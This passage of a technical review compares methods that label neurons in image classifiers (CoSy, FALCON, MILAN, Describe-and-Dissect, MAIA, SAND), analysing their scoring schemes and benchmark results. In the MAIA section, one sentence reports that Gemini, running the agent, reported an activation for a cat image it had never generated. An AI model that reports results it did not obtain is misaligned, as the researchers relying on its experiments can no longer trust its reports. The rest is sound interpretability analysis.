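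### Lower layers, and FALCON without its filters

In a second experiment, Kopf and colleagues examined how scores change with depth. They randomly picked 50 neurons from each of the four main blocks of layers (layers 1 to 4) and from the output layer of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They added FALCON to the comparison, but could apply it only to layers 2 to 4.

Every method's scores generally fall towards the lower layers, and the drop is clearer in MAD than in AUC. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect score well above the other two methods throughout. MILAN scores low, and FALCON scores lowest, with an average AUC below 0.5.

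CoSy concludes that descriptions of lower layers are less accurate. Its examples from layer 2 support this, because synthetic images optimised to activate these neurons show simple patterns, while the labelling methods mostly described more complex things. INVERT had little chance of describing the simple patterns because it could choose only from category labels, and ImageNet has no category for a diagonal edge or a patch of green.

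But scores would probably fall even if every description were perfect, because simple patterns are common. By the formula for the best attainable MAD, a perfectly described on-off neuron whose feature appears in half of the control photographs can score at most 1. Its AUC can be at most 0.75, with ties counted as half. Edges and plain colours may well appear in at least half of all photographs. The experiment therefore cannot separate how much of the fall in MAD comes from poorer descriptions and how much from the lower maximum score.

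Average pooling complicates scoring in early layers, where feature maps are large. In ResNet18, the maps have 56 by 56 values in layer 1, compared with 7 by 7 in layer 4. For an edge detector, the mean over a large map mostly measures how much of the picture consists of the edges it detects, so a picture of one crisp edge would get a low activation even though it shows exactly what the neuron detects.

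The opposite error is also possible, and more worrying. A neuron that detects fine grids would probably respond strongly to generated pictures of crossword puzzles, so "crossword puzzle" would get a high AUC though the neuron detects only grids. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect score well in lower layers, and there are examples of methods naming complex objects for neurons that detect simple patterns, which suggests that this error may be common. A high score in early layers shows that pictures of the named object contain something the neuron detects, but it doesn't show that the neuron detects the object itself.

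Kopf and colleagues tested a modified version of FALCON. The original describes only neurons that it counts as "explainable", meaning those with more than ten strongly activating images and a CLIP cosine similarity above 0.8. In ResNet18, only 7 of 128 neurons passed in layer 2, 5 of 256 in layer 3 and 15 of 512 in layer 4, so FALCON would normally leave about 97% of the neurons in these layers undescribed. To get 50 random neurons per layer, as for the other methods, the researchers set both thresholds to 0.

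Testing FALCON without its filters put it at a disadvantage, because it had to describe neurons that its designers considered unsuitable. The filters are part of the method, and a method that leaves most neurons unlabeled may be more useful than one that labels them all and is often wrong.

Kopf and colleagues therefore also ran the original version of FALCON and compared all the methods on the 27 neurons it accepts. FALCON still had low MAD scores, as did MILAN, while INVERT and CLIP-Dissect scored well. So these neurons have high-scoring descriptions that FALCON did not find. With five to 15 neurons per layer, a single extreme value can shift an average MAD considerably, so the exact figures mean little. Still, switching off the filters is evidently not the only reason for FALCON's low scores.

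Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute FALCON's poor result to cropping. They argue that its crops are often hard to interpret and lead to misleading or overly broad descriptions. For example, a crop of corded white fur could show a dog, a rug or a mop. This explanation is plausible, but FALCON also differs from CLIP-Dissect in taking its words from web captions, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of cropping.

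### Are MILAN's phrases wrong, or only hard to draw?

Kopf and colleagues report that MILAN tends to produce abstract phrases such as "white areas", "similar patterns" and even "nothing", and they concede that the difficulty of drawing these probably contributed significantly to its low scores. For example, the prompt "realistic photo of a close up of nothing" gives SDXL no clear subject to draw. A MILAN description could therefore score low even if it is right.

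Their defence, that a phrase too vague to draw is also of little use to people, holds for "nothing" and "similar patterns" but not for phrases like "white areas", which are easy to check against photographs and awkward only as prompts. A person can sort photographs by how much white they contain, and so can a few lines of code that count bright pixels. The phrase is therefore definite, and it may be true of some neurons. But the generator has to choose what to make white, and a close-up of a white wall, a snowfield and a sheet of paper differ in other ways that a neuron might respond to.

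MILAN's training helps explain why it produces both sorts of description. Its annotators wrote "similar patterns" about image regions they were looking at, which was reasonable because anyone who saw the regions would know which patterns they meant. CoSy scores the phrase without those images. That is a fair test of a description that people will read in a list, but the annotators' task was to describe images that were in view.

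By a rough calculation, between two thirds and nine tenths of MILAN's descriptions would have to be impossible to draw for this problem to explain its whole gap with CLIP-Dissect. The calculation assumes that undrawable descriptions score 0.5 on average and that MILAN's other descriptions are as good as CLIP-Dissect's. On ResNet18, where CLIP-Dissect scores 0.93, a share q of undrawable descriptions would give MILAN an average AUC of 0.93 − 0.43q. MILAN's actual score is 0.61, which requires a q of 0.74. The same calculation gives 0.64 for the Places365 version of ResNet50, 0.81 for DenseNet161 and 0.89 for ViT-B/16.

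That seems like a lot, but it assumes that undrawable phrases score 0.5. A prompt such as "white areas" or "nothing" may produce nearly empty pictures, and a neuron that detects objects could easily respond less to these than to ordinary photographs. If undrawable phrases scored 0.3, they would need to make up only about half of the descriptions on ResNet18. Such pictures might also help explain the 0.44 on the ImageNet version of ResNet50. A few odd phrases are therefore unlikely to explain MILAN's lower score, but a large number of them still could.

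Kopf and colleagues also suggest that MILAN scored low because it was built for convolutional neurons. It uses a neuron's feature map to find the regions it describes, but a neuron in the second-to-last layer outputs only a single number. This may have lowered MILAN's score in the main benchmark, but it cannot be the full explanation, because MILAN also scored low in layers 1 to 4 of ResNet18, where every neuron has a feature map.

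Testing MILAN's phrases without a generator could settle the dispute. Researchers could ask people to pick photographs that fit "white areas" and then measure the neuron's activation on them. If the photographs activated the neuron strongly and the generated images did not, the generator would be at fault. In a simpler test, people would judge whether the generated images fit the phrase, and researchers would compare the labelling methods only on descriptions that passed. Until someone runs such a test, the benchmark is stronger evidence that MILAN's phrases work badly as prompts than that they describe neurons badly.

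## Describe-and-Dissect: choosing among candidate descriptions

Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) writes free phrases, as MILAN does. It uses generated images to choose which of five candidate descriptions to return, whereas CoSy uses them to score a description that a labelling method has already returned. Bai, Iyer and colleagues introduced the method in *Describe-and-Dissect* in March 2024. In 2025, Bai and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* under the title *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*. Two of them, Oikarinen and Weng, had earlier developed CLIP-Dissect.

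DnD requires no training. It chains a ready-made image captioner, language model and text-to-image model, so a user can replace any of them with a newer one. The method resembles Singh and colleagues' procedure for text modules, but uses generated images instead of generated sentences.

### From photographs to five candidates

DnD starts with a pool of photographs, in the main experiments the ImageNet validation set together with Broden, and finds those that activate the neuron most. Much of a photograph may have nothing to do with the neuron, so DnD also crops out the parts that seem responsible. It splits the neuron's feature map into high and low values with Otsu's method, a standard way to choose a threshold in image processing. Otsu's method picks the threshold that maximises

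(share of high values) × (share of low values) × (mean of high values − mean of low values)²

DnD then crops the largest high-activation regions from the photograph, skipping any that overlap too much with an earlier crop. It adds the crops to the pool, so the neuron's top images can be whole photographs or crops. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute DnD's low CoSy scores in their 2026 comparison to the crops, but Bai and colleagues show examples in which cropping removed irrelevant objects from the descriptions.

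BLIP, an image captioning model, writes a caption for each top image. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo first removes unneeded detail from the captions. It is then given all the simplified captions and prompted for a single label of one to five words that covers most of what they have in common. The prompt includes two worked examples. In one, the captions mention a red tractor, a red dress and a red car, and the answer is "red-themed scenes".

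This step produces the five candidates. They are presumably five answers to the same request, since the prompt asks for a single label, and they can be nearly identical. When Bai and colleagues tried a newer captioner, BLIP-2, all five candidates for one neuron were "school bus transportation". Generated images can't improve the description when the candidates are all the same.

Descriptions based on BLIP and BLIP-2 captions were similar, with an average CLIP similarity of 0.87, though BLIP-2 sometimes led to vaguer ones, such as "textures and objects" where BLIP had led to "gold and yellow objects/backgrounds". Replacing the captions with single words from CLIP-Dissect's list of 20,000 caused odder failures. For an output neuron that detects hummingbirds, the captions just repeated "hummer". GPT replied that it needed more context, and DnD returned this reply as the neuron's description.

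### Ranking fifty generated images

Stable Diffusion generates ten images for each candidate, and the network processes all 50. DnD sorts them by the neuron's activation, so that rank 1 is the image that activates the neuron most and rank 50 the one that activates it least. If a candidate's ten ranks, from best to worst, are r₁ to r₁₀, Bai and colleagues consider these scores, all of which are better when higher:

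- Mean is −(r₁ + … + r₁₀)/10, the average rank with a minus sign.
- TopK Squared is −(r₁² + … + r₅²)/5, which uses only the candidate's five best images.
- Image Products is the average CLIP cosine similarity between the neuron's top images and those of the candidate's generated images that activate the neuron most.
- TopK Squared + Image Products, the default, is (5 − p) × Image Products, where p is the candidate's place from 1 to 5 on TopK Squared.

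Mean and TopK Squared can disagree when some of a candidate's images rank much higher than others. Suppose one candidate's images have ranks 1 to 5 and 46 to 50, and another's have ranks 6 to 15. The second scores higher on Mean (−10.5 against −25.5), but the first scores higher on TopK Squared (−11 against −66). Bai and colleagues ignore the worst five images so that a few bad ones don't ruin a good description's score, but this also helps descriptions that are too broad. If a neuron detects one breed of dog and half the images for "dog" show that breed, TopK Squared ignores the other half, so "dog" can still score well.

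The default score multiplies the similarity by 4 for the first-place candidate, 3 for the second, then 2, 1 and 0. This can change the outcome. Suppose a neuron detects blue water, and its top photographs mostly show sharks because sharks in this collection usually swim in blue water.

| Candidate | Ranks | Mean | TopK Squared | Multiplier | CLIP similarity | Default score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
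| "blue ocean water" | 1–10 | −5.5 | −11 | 4 | 0.60 | 2.40 |
| "swimming shark" | 11–20 | −15.5 | −171 | 3 | 0.82 | 2.46 |
| "large fish" | 21–30 | −25.5 | −531 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| "scuba diving" | 31–40 | −35.5 | −1,091 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| "aquarium visit" | 41–50 | −45.5 | −1,851 | 0 | 0.68 | 0 |

Every generated image of blue water activates the neuron more than every generated image of a shark, yet Image Products chooses "swimming shark" because the shark images look more like the top photographs. The generated images were supposed to expose this kind of mistake, but Image Products uses the photographs again when it scores the descriptions.

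The default score probably seldom overturns the ranking in this way. The second candidate needs a similarity more than a third higher than the first's, and the third candidate more than twice as high. The average similarities in CoSy's test of prompts differed by less than a third, so a lead of that size would be large. The multipliers also give the first candidate the same advantage whether it beats the second narrowly or by a wide margin on TopK Squared.

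### One candidate always wins

Unlike CoSy, DnD has no control photographs at this stage and compares the candidates' images only with one another. The Mean score is in fact AUC in another form, with the other candidates' 40 images as the control set. Without ties,

average rank = 5.5 + 40 × (1 − AUC)

In the example, each "swimming shark" image activates the neuron more strongly than 30 of the 40 images from the other candidates, so the description has an average rank of 15.5 and an AUC of 0.75. The ranks from 1 to 50 always average 25.5, so the AUCs of the five candidates always average 0.5. One candidate's AUC can therefore rise only if another's falls, whether all five descriptions are excellent or all are wrong.

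A candidate can therefore get a perfect score by beating four bad ones. If none of the candidates has anything to do with the neuron, the images generated from one of them will still activate it more than the others do, and DnD will return that candidate without indicating that the description is wrong. The same images might get an AUC of 0.5 against control photographs.

Bai and colleagues show such cases from a test that used BLIP's captions as the candidates, without GPT. For one neuron in ResNet-50, the captions included "perfored perfored sheet" and "a baby bi bi bi bi", and the selection step chose "black and white che che". The top images of another neuron had only the colour orange in common. Its candidates included colourful wires, a spider web and a person in red socks, and the selection step chose "a pile of oranges". Pictures of oranges would activate such a neuron strongly because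 they contain a lot of orange. This was the best candidate available, but none of the candidates named the colour. GPT's summaries make such poor sets of candidates less likely, but the selection step can't detect them when they occur.

A minimum score would be easy to add, because DnD already records the neuron's activations on the whole pool of photographs to find the top images. It could compare those activations with the neuron's activations on the ten images generated from the winning description, and leave the neuron without a description if the AUC is too low.

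Comparing candidates with one another reduces bias from the image generator. If Stable Diffusion's pictures have a texture or tidy composition that activates the neuron more than natural photographs do, this affects all five candidates about equally and mostly cancels out in the ranks. In CoSy, it would raise the generated images above the controls. However, DnD's candidates tend to be close alternatives, which are harder to separate than the correct and random names in CoSy's check, and ten images are few for such fine distinctions. Images of the same phrase tend to activate a neuron similarly, so a candidate could take all ten top places because its pictures happen to share a background that activates the neuron.

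### How much selection adds

To measure how much the generated images contribute, Bai and colleagues compared the full method with a version without the selection step. They picked 50 neurons at random from each of the four main blocks of layers in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Volunteers rated the descriptions from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had produced them. Each neuron received two ratings, for a total of 400.

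| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without selection | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| With selection | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.97 |

Selection raised the average by 0.13 points, with no gain in layer 1. In one of the clearer successes, it replaced "visual elements" with "colorful festive settings" for a neuron in layer 2. Bai and colleagues suggest that layer 1 showed no gain because its neurons detect a limited range of simple features, so the candidate descriptions differ less.

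The overall gain of 0.13 is small and imprecisely estimated. Ratings in the paper's larger study with paid workers had a standard deviation of about 0.9. If the volunteers' ratings varied as much and each version got 400 of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.06, which is about half the gain. For a single layer, the standard error would be about 0.13, so there could easily be a small gain in layer 1 despite the measured zero, and the gains of 0.23 and 0.24 in layers 2 and 3 are also uncertain.

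The volunteers' task may also have missed part of the benefit of selection. If people judge a description only by whether it fits the neuron's top images, they could rate "blue water" and "swimming shark" equally well for photographs of sharks in blue water. Selection could then replace the wrong phrase with the right one without changing the rating.

Bai and colleagues compared the scoring functions using the same setup, but left out neurons that the raters considered uninterpretable. Across 276 ratings, Mean averaged 3.95, TopK Squared 3.91 and the default combined score 3.93. They conclude that DnD does not depend on the choice of scoring function, and chose the combined score as the default even though Mean, the simplest function, rated slightly higher.

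The largest difference, 0.04, is well within the noise, so it is no reason to prefer any of the three functions. The functions could still differ in quality, because the test was too small to detect a difference of 0.1 reliably. Their ratings would also be close if they usually chose the same candidate, or ones that mean nearly the same. Layer 1 had a wider spread, with 3.95 for Mean and 3.73 for TopK Squared. In layer 4, the default method averaged 3.78 in this test and 4.13 in the test of selection, although this test dropped uninterpretable neurons, which should have raised the ratings. Average ratings evidently vary between rounds by more than selection adds, so only comparisons within a round are informative.

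### The crowdsourced comparison

The main evidence for DnD is a study with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Bai and colleagues compared DnD with Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect on 200 randomly chosen neurons from each of the four blocks of ResNet-50, and on 50 from each block of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. For each neuron, three workers saw its top ten images with the four methods' descriptions, rated from 1 to 5 how well each description fitted most of the images, and chose the best description.

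| ResNet-50, average of four layers | Mean rating | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|
| DnD | 4.15 | 50.89% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.11% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.29% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.71% |

Workers chose DnD's description as the best most often in every layer of both networks. On ResNet-18, they chose it between 44% and 62% of the time, depending on the layer, and CLIP-Dissect's at most 23% of the time. These gaps are far too large to be due to chance.

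Bai and colleagues kept a response only if the worker had rated the description they chose as best at least as high as every other. This left 1,744 of 2,400 responses for ResNet-50 and 443 of 600 for ResNet-18, so about a quarter were discarded. Someone who clicked at random would still pass this check 36% of the time. If all the discarded responses came from such people, about a fifth of the remaining responses for ResNet-50 are random too. Careless answers may have reduced DnD's lead but are unlikely to have created it, because random choices move every method's share towards 25%. Under the same assumption, careful workers would have chosen DnD about 58% of the time.

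The choice of images is a more serious concern. The workers saw the photographs with the highest average-pooled activation, and DnD uses the same criterion to find the images it captions. They therefore judged DnD's summary of BLIP's captions on much the same images that BLIP had captioned. MILAN's training data came from images with the highest maximum activation, and Bai and colleagues acknowledge that showing those would probably have been better for MILAN. They also did not highlight the regions that activate the neuron, because they considered the information in their crops similar. MILAN and Network Dissection describe such regions, so a correct description like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" would be hard to recognise in an unmarked photograph. Bai and colleagues write that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt".

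The task also can't penalise descriptions for being too broad. When Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, had workers judge photographs from across the whole range of activations, DnD no longer led CLIP-Dissect on average. DnD is especially likely to benefit when broad phrases aren't penalised, because its prompt asks GPT for a label that covers most of the captions. One of its descriptions in the paper is "tools and activities", which would fit many photographs that don't activate the neuron.

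Selection can account for only a small part of DnD's lead. It added 0.13 points in the volunteers' test, while DnD was 0.48 points ahead of CLIP-Dissect on ResNet-50. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because the raters and neurons differed, but they suggest that most of the lead comes from the captions and GPT's summaries, and that DnD would have scored highest in this study without generating any images. Bai and colleagues propose that other labelling methods could apply the selection step to their own best few descriptions. They have not tested this, but doing so would better measure how much the generated images help.

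### Checks without human raters

Bai and colleagues also ran tests that don't depend on what people see in a neuron's top images. On the output neurons of ResNet-50, they compared the descriptions with the category names. DnD's average CLIP similarity to the correct name was 0.76 and MILAN's was 0.71. The gap was wider with mpnet, a text-only encoder, where DnD averaged 0.46 and MILAN averaged 0.28.

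Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) left out CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection because their word lists can contain the answer. But Oikarinen and Weng had measured a similarity of 0.79 for CLIP-Dissect, slightly higher than DnD's, using a list of 20,000 common words that probably lacks many ImageNet categories, such as dog breeds. DnD's phrasing may lower its similarity. It described the hummingbird neuron as "hummingbird sightings", which a person would accept as correct, but this is further from the category name than "hummingbird" alone would be.

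Hidden neurons have no category names, so Bai and colleagues used the descriptions that people had written for MILAN's training data as the reference. They took 103 neurons from ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, for which at least two of the three annotators roughly agreed. By CLIP similarity, DnD came first with 0.777, followed by MILAN with 0.770 and CLIP-Dissect with 0.739. By mpnet similarity, the ranking was reversed. Describing every neuron with the word "depictions" scored higher than all three methods on both measures.

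Bai and colleagues conclude that the human descriptions are too noisy to serve as a standard, and the annotators' disagreement supports this. The similarity measures may also be part of the problem. If a word with almost no content scores 0.786 on CLIP similarity, then values in the 0.7s, including the 0.76 on output neurons, are weak evidence of accuracy. The average of 0.87 between BLIP's and BLIP-2's descriptions is weaker evidence of agreement for the same reason.

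The most informative of these tests checks whether a description predicts how the neuron responds to unfamiliar photographs. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 categories, mostly broader than ImageNet's. For each category, Bai and colleagues found the neuron in layer 4 of ResNet-50 whose description was closest in meaning to the category's name. They then used AUC to measure how well the neuron's activation separates photographs of that category from the others.

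| | MILAN | DnD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.65 | 0.74 |

This test is close to CoSy's but uses natural photographs instead of generated images, so the result doesn't depend on how easy a phrase is to draw. MILAN's descriptions again did worse than DnD's, which suggests that they are less informative. The test is narrow because it uses only the neurons whose descriptions best match a category name and includes no other labelling method. A neuron in layer 4 may also respond only partly to a CIFAR category, so it is unclear how close to 1 the AUC could get with ideal descriptions.

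### Where the method fails

Generating images can't help DnD select the right description if no candidate mentions the concept the neuron stands for. For example, DnD described the output neuron for the Ibizan hound, a breed of dog, as "dogs and their activities". BLIP's captions probably called the animals dogs without naming the breed, so GPT could only summarise them as dogs.

A related limitation is that GPT works from BLIP's captions of the images, so it can only recover a feature that the captions mention. DnD therefore probably can't describe purely visual features, such as contrast or an object's position, which neurons in lower layers sometimes detect. If the captions have little else in common, the summary can become strained. When Bai and colleagues took the photographs from CIFAR-100, DnD described one neuron as "objects with verticality and roundness", which would be as awkward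 to draw as some of MILAN's descriptions.

DnD also uses only the images that activate a neuron most, so it may miss what weaker activations have in common. If a neuron responds to several unrelated things, a single label must either name one of them or describe them all vaguely. Bai and colleagues offer a variant that returns several of the top candidates, dropping any whose CLIP similarity to a better one exceeds 0.81. For one neuron in layer 2, this variant returned polka dots and metal textures, and added that they are mostly black and white. But it can only return meanings that GPT has put into separate candidates, and GPT is prompted to describe what most of the captions share.

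Generated images may differ from anything the network saw in training. Bai and colleagues reply that a description should hold for all inputs, so a neuron described as "car" should respond to every kind of car, and if it doesn't, a narrower description would be better. This is a good answer for unusual cars but a weaker one for oddities of the generator, such as unnatural textures, which are not part of what anyone means by "car".

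Finally, DnD is slow, taking about 39 seconds per neuron on one data-centre graphics card, or about 22 hours for the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet-50. CLIP-Dissect is far faster. Bai and colleagues have not optimised their code for speed, and running it on several graphics cards could reduce the time.

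## MAIA and SAND: generated images used to compare a new method with older ones

Kopf and colleagues built CoSy to compare existing labelling methods. The MAIA and SAND teams designed their own generated-image tests to find out whether these newer methods improved on older ones.

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann et al., 2024) describes MAIA, which investigates a neuron by experimenting on it. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that takes both text and images, writes a short Python program, looks at the result, revises its hypotheses and writes the next program. It often starts by retrieving the 15 ImageNet validation photographs that activate the neuron most. It can also write prompts for Stable Diffusion and measure the neuron's activation on the generated images. If the top photographs show bow ties, for example, it can generate a bow tie on a pet and another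 on a child to test whether the wearer affects the activation. When it is confident, it returns a description and a short label.

### Forty-two prompts for each neuron

CoSy puts a description into a fixed template and changes only the seed. In MAIA's test, a language model writes the prompts:

1. GPT-4 reads each description of the neuron and writes seven prompts for images that should activate it strongly. For "intricate masks", these include a Venetian mask and a tribal mask. It also writes seven neutral prompts that have nothing to do with the description, such as a red bus or a field of flowers.
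2. The researchers pool the prompts written from MAIA's, MILAN's and a human expert's descriptions, which makes 42.
3. A second instance of GPT-4 sees one description at a time and picks the seven prompts in the pool that fit it best and the seven that fit it least.
4. DALL-E 3, OpenAI's text-to-image model, generates the images, and the researchers average the neuron's activation over each set of seven.

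A good description should have a high average on the positive images and a low one on the neutral images.

Images of seven different masks test the description "masks" better than many near-copies of one mask would, so this procedure avoids CoSy's problem with broad descriptions. It should also work better for MILAN's abstract phrases, because GPT-4 can turn "white areas" into a snowfield or a sheet of paper. But the score then depends partly on how GPT-4 interprets the phrase.

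Pooling the prompts is meant to expose incomplete descriptions. Suppose a neuron detects trains and dogs, but one method describes it only as "trains". GPT-4 may pick a dog prompt from another method's set as a neutral prompt for "trains", and the resulting image will raise the neuron's average activation on neutral images. The penalty is probably mild. If the other two descriptions contribute three dog prompts each, the pool has 27 prompts that don't mention trains, and six of them are about dogs. Seven prompts chosen at random from those 27 would typically include only one or two about dogs.

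Pooling the prompts also makes each description's score depend on the other descriptions. A vague description can benefit from good prompts written from a better one, which narrows the gap between methods. If all the descriptions miss what the neuron detects, none of the prompts is likely to show it. Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge that the test mainly distinguishes between labelling methods and is informative only if some of them lead to relevant prompts.

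### Neutral images or natural photographs as the baseline

Because CoSy's baseline consists of photographs, any general difference between a neuron's responses to generated and real images affects the score. The shift was slightly upward on output neurons but may be downward on hidden neurons. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) examines hidden neurons of InceptionV3, a convolutional classifier, with confirmed labels such as "desk" and "skyscraper". Images from Stable Diffusion activated the relevant neurons less than real images did, and the real image produced the higher activation in up to 95.9% of cases. Correct descriptions of such neurons would therefore score too low against a baseline of photographs.

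With generated neutral images, both sets come from the same generator, so a shift that affects all its images equally cancels out, as it does in DnD's ranking. However, the baseline then depends on the prompt writer. Seven prompts chosen because they fit the description least will rarely produce images of similar things, whereas CoSy's 50,000 photographs include some. If a neuron responds to all furry animals and a method calls it "dogs", the neutral images will probably show buses and flowers rather than cats, and the mistake will go unnoticed unless another description adds cats to the pool. Seven images are also too few to estimate the normal spread of a neuron's activations, which CoSy needs for MAD.

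### MAIA against MILAN and human experts

Rott Shaham and colleagues tested 100 neurons from a range of layers in each of three networks: ResNet-152, a DINO vision transformer, and the image encoder of a CLIP model based on ResNet-50. Eight interpretability researchers described a quarter of the neurons using MAIA's tools. They typically needed seven rounds of experiments per neuron, and up to 39 for the hardest.

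The preprint that Rott Shaham and colleagues released in April 2024 gives the scores by layer. The averages below are in raw activation units.

| Network | Descriptions by | Positive images | Neutral images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | MILAN | 2.99 | 1.42 | 1.57 |
| | MAIA | 3.50 | 1.33 | 2.17 |
| | Human experts | 4.15 | 1.34 | 2.81 |
| DINO | MILAN | 1.03 | −0.32 | 1.35 |
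| | MAIA | 1.93 | −0.22 | 2.15 |
| | Human experts | 2.75 | −0.55 | 3.30 |
| CLIP | MILAN | 2.79 | 1.74 | 1.05 |
| | MAIA | 3.41 | 1.75 | 1.66 |
| | Human experts | 3.29 | 1.89 | 1.40 |

Three of the DINO figures in the table differ from the averages printed in the preprint, because those averages do not match the preprint's values for individual layers. The preprint gives 0.54 for MAIA's neutral images, and 1.97 and −0.23 for the human experts. The table's averages weight each layer by its number of neurons, a method that closely reproduces the preprint's other averages.

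MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks. Rott Shaham and colleagues also describe MAIA as "often on par" with the experts, which is generous for ResNet-152 and DINO. However, the experts' averages come from only about 25 neurons per network, and the preprint's table has no margins of error.

Nearly all of MAIA's lead over MILAN comes from late layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, the average activation on positive images is 7.10 for MAIA and 5.41 for MILAN, while in the earlier layers the two methods differ by at most 0.05. Neurons with large activations dominate an average of raw values, so a few late layers can determine the overall ranking. Rott Shaham and colleagues report that the ranking stays the same when they convert activations to percentiles, which partly addresses this problem.

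The test hardly works in some early layers. In the first block of CLIP's encoder, the average activation for MAIA's descriptions is 2.10 on positive images and 2.07 on neutral ones. The experts' descriptions do worse, with 1.65 on positive images and 2.15 on neutral ones. All of these descriptions may be wrong, but a neuron that detects a common edge or texture would also respond to a neutral image, such as one of a red bus, even if it were described correctly.

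### When the method and the test use similar tools

While MAIA is still looking for a description, before the test, it generates images from phrases with a text-to-image model and sees which ones activate the neuron. Its instructions are to update its hypotheses only when activations are higher than in previous experiments, so it searches for something close to what the test measures. MILAN works only from photographs. The experts had the same tools as MAIA, so MAIA has this advantage over MILAN but not over the experts.

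The overlap is partial, because MAIA explores with Stable Diffusion 1.5 while the test images come from DALL-E 3. Rott Shaham and colleagues also varied MAIA's tools on the neurons the experts had described. The table shows the positive average minus the neutral average.

| Network | Photographs only | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 1.99 | 2.23 | 3.11 |
| DINO | 1.85 | 2.21 | 2.15 |
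| CLIP | 0.44 | 1.87 | 2.44 |

Generating images helped MAIA on every network, most of all on CLIP. Switching from Stable Diffusion to DALL-E 3 helped further on two of the three. Rott Shaham and colleagues take this to mean that MAIA is limited by the quality of its tools, and Stable Diffusion sometimes fails to follow prompts, for example by adding a flag to "a flagpole without a flag". But DALL-E 3 also generates the test images, so MAIA may have benefited from using the same generator in its experiments. Test images from a third generator would help distinguish between these explanations.

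Another experiment used no generated test images. Participants read a neuron's description and had to pick, from four sets of four ImageNet photographs, the set that strongly activated the neuron. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 66% | 79% | 85% |
| CLIP | 57% | 65% | 70% |
| DINO | 48% | 67% | 81% |

The margins of error are four to six percentage points. MAIA again beats MILAN, so the shared tools don't fully explain its lead. The experts score higher than MAIA on all three networks, with a clear lead on DINO, where they also did better in the image test. However, the participants only had to tell strongly activating photographs from random ones, so a somewhat too broad or too narrow description could still lead them to the right set.

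Experimenting can also lead MAIA to a description that is too narrow. In one case, a generated underwater image activated a neuron more than any of the top photographs had, and MAIA stopped experimenting and returned a description specific to that image. Averaging the neuron's activation over positive images may not penalise this error, since images of the narrow subject may well activate the neuron strongly.

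MAIA also depends heavily on the model that runs it. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with early 2024 versions of LLaVA-NeXT, a freely available model, or Google's Gemini, the agents tended to describe images instead of revising their hypotheses, and copied example code from the instructions. Gemini once reported an activation for a cat image it had never generated. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a compact version of MAIA's instructions for models that run locally. These instructions call for small experiments of one to three prompts or edits, and the agent has to conclude after 25 rounds.

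### Artificial neurons with a known function

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons to test descriptions against a known answer. Each combines two existing models. Grounding DINO finds objects that match a text, and SAM outlines them. The neuron returns the outlined region, and its activation is Grounding DINO's confidence that the object is there. MAIA can experiment on it exactly as it would on a real neuron.

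About half of these neurons detect a single thing, such as stripes or tails. Others respond to either of two things, such as trains or instruments. The rest respond to one thing only when another is also in the picture, such as a dog only when there is also a leash. The concepts come from the human annotations collected for MILAN.

Ten workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk compared each pair of descriptions with the true description and chose the closer match. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. They preferred the experts' to MILAN's 83% of the time.

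The 53% result is effectively a tie, because its margin of error should be about seven percentage points. The experts described only a quarter of the artificial neurons, so the figure is based on roughly 210 judgments. The paper reports a margin of 0.1 points, which is far too small. The result against MILAN is much more reliable, with a margin of about three points.

A forced choice shows which description is closer but not whether either is right. In the paper's example, the true description is "tail", and the options are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is better, but it is too narrow for a neuron that responds to any tail. A method's descriptions could be chosen in most such comparisons and still be somewhat wrong.

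Like Singh and colleagues' artificial text modules, each of these neurons is sure to have a short description. Rott Shaham and colleagues point out that their detector cannot imitate neurons that respond to edges, or to a wheel-and-spoke pattern found in both flowers and bicycle tyres. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about early layers, where MAIA had almost no lead over MILAN. Researchers could still use the artificial neurons to check the image test itself, by scoring each true description alongside the proposed ones and seeing whether it scores highest.

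### SAND: the share of images that activate a neuron strongly

*SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) returns to a simpler kind of test. Its method, Spatially-Aware open-set Network Dissection, masks out the parts of each top photograph that do not activate the neuron, then uses CLIP to match what is left to a list of more than 190,000 words and phrases. Unlike MAIA, SAND does not generate images to find its description, so generated images can test it more independently.

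Stable Diffusion 2.1 makes the images from ten templates, including "a photo of", "a close up of" and "in sunlight". The researchers chose the templates by inspecting images for quality and variety. The score, which they call the activation fraction, is

activation fraction = (number of generated images with activation above t) ÷ (number of generated images)

where t is the activation that only the top 1% of the neuron's ordinary inputs exceed. This is a measure of precision, the share of images fitting the description that activate the neuron strongly. Unlike with AUC and MAD, every image either passes a high bar or fails.

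Srinivas and colleagues also raised the threshold to the top 0.1%. The table gives the results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with standard errors for the two leading methods.

| Layer | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | SAND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.143 | 0.154 ± 0.032 | 0.239 ± 0.040 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.080 | 0.143 ± 0.025 | 0.158 ± 0.023 |
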